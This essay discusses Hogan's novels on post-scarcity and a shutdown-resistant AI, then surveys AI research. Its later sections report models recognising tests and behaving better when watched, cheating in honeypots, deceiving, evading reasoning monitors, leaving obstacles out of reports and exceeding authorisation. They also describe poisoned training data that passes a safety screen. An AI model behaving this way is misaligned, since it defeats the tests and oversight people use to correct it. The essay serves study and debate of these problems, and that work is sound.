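The Libertarian Futurist Society gave *Voyage from Yesteryear* its Prometheus Award for best novel in 1983. Grossberg (2019), the society's founder, praised the book in *Authoritarian imperialism vs. free-market anarchy in an interstellar future* as one of the few depictions of a libertarian anarchist society. Grossberg sees Chiron as representing individual liberty and the expedition as representing the power of the state. Fernhout also admires Chiron's society, while calling for a basic income, better public planning and a larger gift economy, in which people share goods and work without payment.

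Neither programme matches Chiron exactly. A free market needs prices, and the Chironians have no money and no government to collect taxes or pay a basic income. The gift economy is closest to how they live, and Fernhout's public programmes make more sense as a route towards such a society than as a description of it.

Hogan's own politics don't settle the matter. In 1993 he told Truesdale that he was "certainly not an Anarchist". He wanted government to control criminals, deter aggressors, back up certain contracts and do very little else. He saw no need for laws "backed by guns" to educate children or care for the elderly, so he would probably have opposed a tax-funded basic income. Yet he also said he was for the Democrats' goals and the Republicans' methods. In Prometheus' *A Sure Bet* (1995), he said he no longer cared much about rival ideologies and that decent societies depend on kindness,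 compassion and tolerance. He made these remarks more than a decade after writing the novel.

Stoddard, in *Economics in science fiction*, questions the idea of post-scarcity, though without discussing Hogan's novel. Every society has had some goods, such as air, that are so plentiful nobody needs to economise on them, and others that people must ration. If a mixture of the two counts as post-scarcity, Stoddard argues, then humans have always lived in it. If the term means that nothing is scarce, it conflicts with biology, because the scarcest necessity always limits population growth. Stoddard also describes a 1958 story by Ralph Williams in which a machine can copy any object, including itself, and a department store survives by selling things that remain scarce.

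This is a strong objection to the Chironians' assumption, as one LibraryThing reader describes it, that the universe contains unlimited resources and people need only the knowledge to reach them. It is less damaging to Fernhout's argument, which requires only enough food, energy and shelter for people to stop fighting over them. Hogan's novel even includes a new scarcity of the kind Stoddard expects. Robots can supply everyone with a house, but only one person can be the most admired engineer on the planet. The Chironians still compete for respect, though losing doesn't leave anyone hungry.

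### Upbringing or plenty?

Noggle doubted Hogan's hopeful view of how people raised in abundance would behave, because the Western generations that had grown up since the book came out seemed petty. A reader who replied to the review thought it far-fetched that ending scarcity would automatically create an Eden, and mentioned the claim that original sin is the one Christian doctrine people can verify by observation.

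Young Westerners are a poor test of Chiron, however. Many grew up with more possessions than their grandparents had, but in a society with money and social rank, and with parents who remembered harder times. If they are petty, plenty alone doesn't prevent pettiness, but plenty combined with a different upbringing still might.

Hogan changes both wealth and upbringing, so his story can't show which one makes the Chironians behave well. He would have needed to include a colony of poor children raised by robots, or one of rich children raised by ordinary families. It is also doubtful that the upbringing would work. A LibraryThing reader objects that monkeys deprived of affection in experiments could not form stable relationships, and that children raised by machines might do no better. The upbringing seems to have influenced Fernhout too, since he lists the novel among the stories that shaped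 his beliefs about education. But raising children differently would take a generation to work, and he wants people to change before they build very powerful AI.

The defecting settlers are a closer comparison for existing societies, because they grew up with scarcity and met abundance later. Many of them adapt, which is encouraging for Fernhout, but Hogan invented their choices, so they are not evidence that real people would do the same. The settlers also join a society that already has houses, robots and patient hosts, whereas people on Earth would have to build their alternative while most of them still thought in terms of scarcity. Hogan also doesn't show whether the method would work a second time. The LibraryThing reader who brought up the monkey experiments also complains that the book ends without dealing with the other settlers on their way to Chiron.

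Defection also works on the *Mayflower II* because its leaders depend on people. Soldiers can leave until their commanders have nobody left to command, and the Chironians have hidden weapons to use against those who remain. Fernhout's remedies include nothing like those weapons. Commanders with the military robots he warns about could lose most of their human followers and still have an army.

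## Do the lessons hold for real AI systems?

Hogan decided that Spartacus would defeat the shutdown plan and that the settlers on Chiron would desert their leaders. He could have given either story the opposite outcome. A sceptic can therefore say that Fernhout learned nothing about real machines or people from the novels.

### Can a novel support a claim about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time, people who heard him bring up advanced AI answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated these stories, he said, as historical cases rather than prophecies, as though the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He compared this to asking whether AI had led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri, which is coincidentally where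 Hogan set Chiron.

The outcome of a plot isn't data, because the author chooses it and has to entertain people, whereas a real historical case can surprise the person who studies it. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films don't show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning or successors, though this may be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots. The peaceful ending on Janus, against nearly impossible odds, also looks like an outcome chosen to make a good story.

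The problem remains even if readers discount happy endings, because a plot also has to follow a single path, while a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes. Yudkowsky showed how badly spreading probability would work in fiction with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. A story combines dozens of guesses, and readers start to think of them as one idea.

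He also put the point in terms of information. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to pick one scenario out of 2<sup>100</sup>. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing about the last two, which only choose among the four remaining scenarios. The Janus scenario is just as specific. It combines a survival instinct, repair drones, a factory and human attackers, and Hogan didn't have to show that this combination was more likely than any other.

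Fernhout can reply that he mostly uses stories for purposes other than forecasting. In his written answers on abundance, he listed stories, poems, songs, plays and novels, alongside ideas and theories, as materials that could help people change their outlook. He and his wife, Cynthia Kurtz, also developed Rakontu, free software that small groups use to share stories and make sense of them together. The World Transformed gives his favourite kind of precedent: Theodore Sturgeon's 1950s story "The Skills of Xanadu" helped inspire Ted Nelson to work on hypertext, which helped lead to the World Wide Web. If so, the story didn't need to be a good prediction, because it gave Nelson something to build, as Hogan's space station did for Fernhout.

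A claim that something is possible also needs less support than a claim that it will happen, since one real example is enough. Chiron is fictional, so it shows that a society without money can be imagined, but it doesn't show that actual people would ever live that way.

Fiction is better at exposing assumptions. Any reader of the Moon accident scene can see that an order to remove a hill includes nothing about the survey crew. Readers don't need to trust Hogan's judgment about the future of computing, because they do the reasoning themselves, as in a philosopher's thought experiment. Yudkowsky's objection has little force here because nobody is treating the outcome as an observation.

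Yudkowsky's objection has more force when Fernhout calls *Voyage from Yesteryear* prescient about how long people cling to scarcity. The evidence for that claim has to come from real events since 1982, but Fernhout learned from the novel what to look for, and anyone who looks for scarcity-minded people will find plenty. Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of other people's fiction was that readers let it replace their own thinking, and he included himself. He once protested that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had seemed weak only because the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was defending the abilities of somebody who didn't exist.

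He also complained that *The Matrix* makes people picture a war between humans and machines and ask who will win. *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* has the same effect, leading readers to worry about a machine that fights back during its trial and forget about one that behaves perfectly until the trial is over.

### Does a trial predict later behaviour?

Spartacus takes a long time to notice that something outside it is causing its troubles, so it can't fake good behavior for the researchers. Its behavior on Janus is probably a fair guide to what it would do on Earth. Developers can't assume the same about current AI models, because a model may recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

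Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time, while an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises from 50 to 83 percent. But if an unsafe model recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 51 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still raise the chance that the model is unsafe to 67 percent.

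The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

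A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document released with it in November, comes closer to measuring whether this awareness affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

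These figures come from cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema credits the company with trying hard to measure the problem but makes two complaints. The card's wording leaves it unclear how common the awareness is, and the card gives little or no information about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. The second complaint is more serious for anybody who wants to rely on the tests. A model that suspects a test might become more honest, or only more cautious, or it might refuse a task that looks artificial, and the 43 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases.

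Anthropic has studied the effect more directly in earlier models by suppressing the internal activity that represents being in a test. Claude Mythos Preview then behaved slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in previous models.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, approached the question from the other side and told the model about the test. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experimenter put it in a honeypot, a task that deliberately offers a chance to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line hardly affected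 the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

The test took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. To save money, the experimenter tested only the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier work, on a task where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat, so the drop may be larger than it would be elsewhere. But the other results point the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other artificial tasks, and at first seemed remarkably honest. It did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with flawed grading, and in some runs it misdescribed its own solutions.

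OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models got similar results on most alignment tests, although the new one more often left known obstacles out of its reports and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. That is a reasonable suspicion, but two equally well-behaved models would also get similar scores, so we can't tell from the scores which is the case.

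Trials are still useful, because bad behaviour is strong evidence even when a model may know it is being tested. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result for Sol was worth knowing whether or not Sol recognised the test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, even though it showed significant rates of evaluation awareness.

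The zero is harder to interpret. OpenAI added in a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Developers also can't count on a model to say when it has recognised a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, but found that Mythos 5 didn't always voice them.

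Dyer's experiment holds up better under this criticism than one might expect. Its most important result is that the crew can't shut Spartacus down, and a failure like that is informative even if the machine knows about the test. The least reliable evidence comes from the earlier period, when Spartacus runs the city well and strengthens the case for connecting it to Earth. A real developer who stopped there would have only that evidence. Dyer's other precaution, isolation, has also proved difficult in practice. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

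### Do machines trained to bite become vicious?

Fernhout would want to know what the developers were training the machine to do. In The World Transformed's profile, he stressed the word "intentionally" when he compared robots built for war or ruthless commerce to dogs bred to bite.

The comparison contains two claims. The first, that a machine built to harm people will harm people, hardly needs testing. The second, that it will also harm its owners, is true only if training a machine for one harmful job affects how it behaves in general. When Fernhout made the comparison, there was little evidence either way.

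In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took language models that already had ordinary safety training and trained them further on about 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing them. None of the examples concerned politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time after this training, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a model after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

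As a control, the team also trained a model on equally insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the broad effect didn't appear after this training or after training on secure code.

The code had the same flaws in both cases, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. In one case the assistant betrayed a trusting user by hiding a security hole, and in the other it wrote the same code because the user had asked for it for a class. This makes Fernhout's stress on intention look better founded than it did when he wrote. The connection is an inference, since his profile appeared long before these experiments and Betley's team wasn't testing his idea.

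The fit is also imperfect because Fernhout meant the intentions of the people who build the machine. Betley's team had the same research aim in both conditions, but the models changed according to the intention implied by the training examples. An army that trained a system on examples presenting force as lawful defence, much as the control presented insecure code as teaching material, might not produce a generally vicious machine. A well-meaning company could produce one by accident if nobody noticed what its training examples implied.

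That kind of accident is closer to what the profile calls "unintentional emergent malevolence", which Fernhout had come to consider a lesser danger than deliberate choices. His own cannibal robots were another example, since he hadn't set out to make them. The experiment suggests that the two dangers are harder to separate than he thought, because a narrow lesson in harming one user can also teach an AI system behavior that nobody intended.

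Researchers also disagree about what the training does to a model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow training as eroding a model's earlier safety training. If this is correct, the models lost some of their restraint more than they acquired a vicious character. A dog that forgets its obedience lessons would then be a better comparison than a dog bred to bite.

A follow-up from Anthropic gives more reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. A developer could therefore inspect a set of training examples, find nothing wrong with them, and still end up with a misaligned model.

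These experiments are very different from the armies and markets Fernhout had in mind. Only about one in five of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were misaligned, and giving an alarming answer in a chat is different from carrying out an attack. A targeting system or a trading program may have no general character that training could corrupt. The experiments also can't show how soldiers would use such a system, whether competition would reward the firm with the most ruthless one, or whether a kinder society would build kinder machines. To study those questions, researchers would have to compare institutions over many years, and they have only a few societies to compare.

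Fernhout also objected that money and skill put into robots that bite can't go into robots that herd sheep, bring food and look after children. This objection doesn't depend on how training generalises, because it would hold even if every military robot obeyed its orders perfectly.
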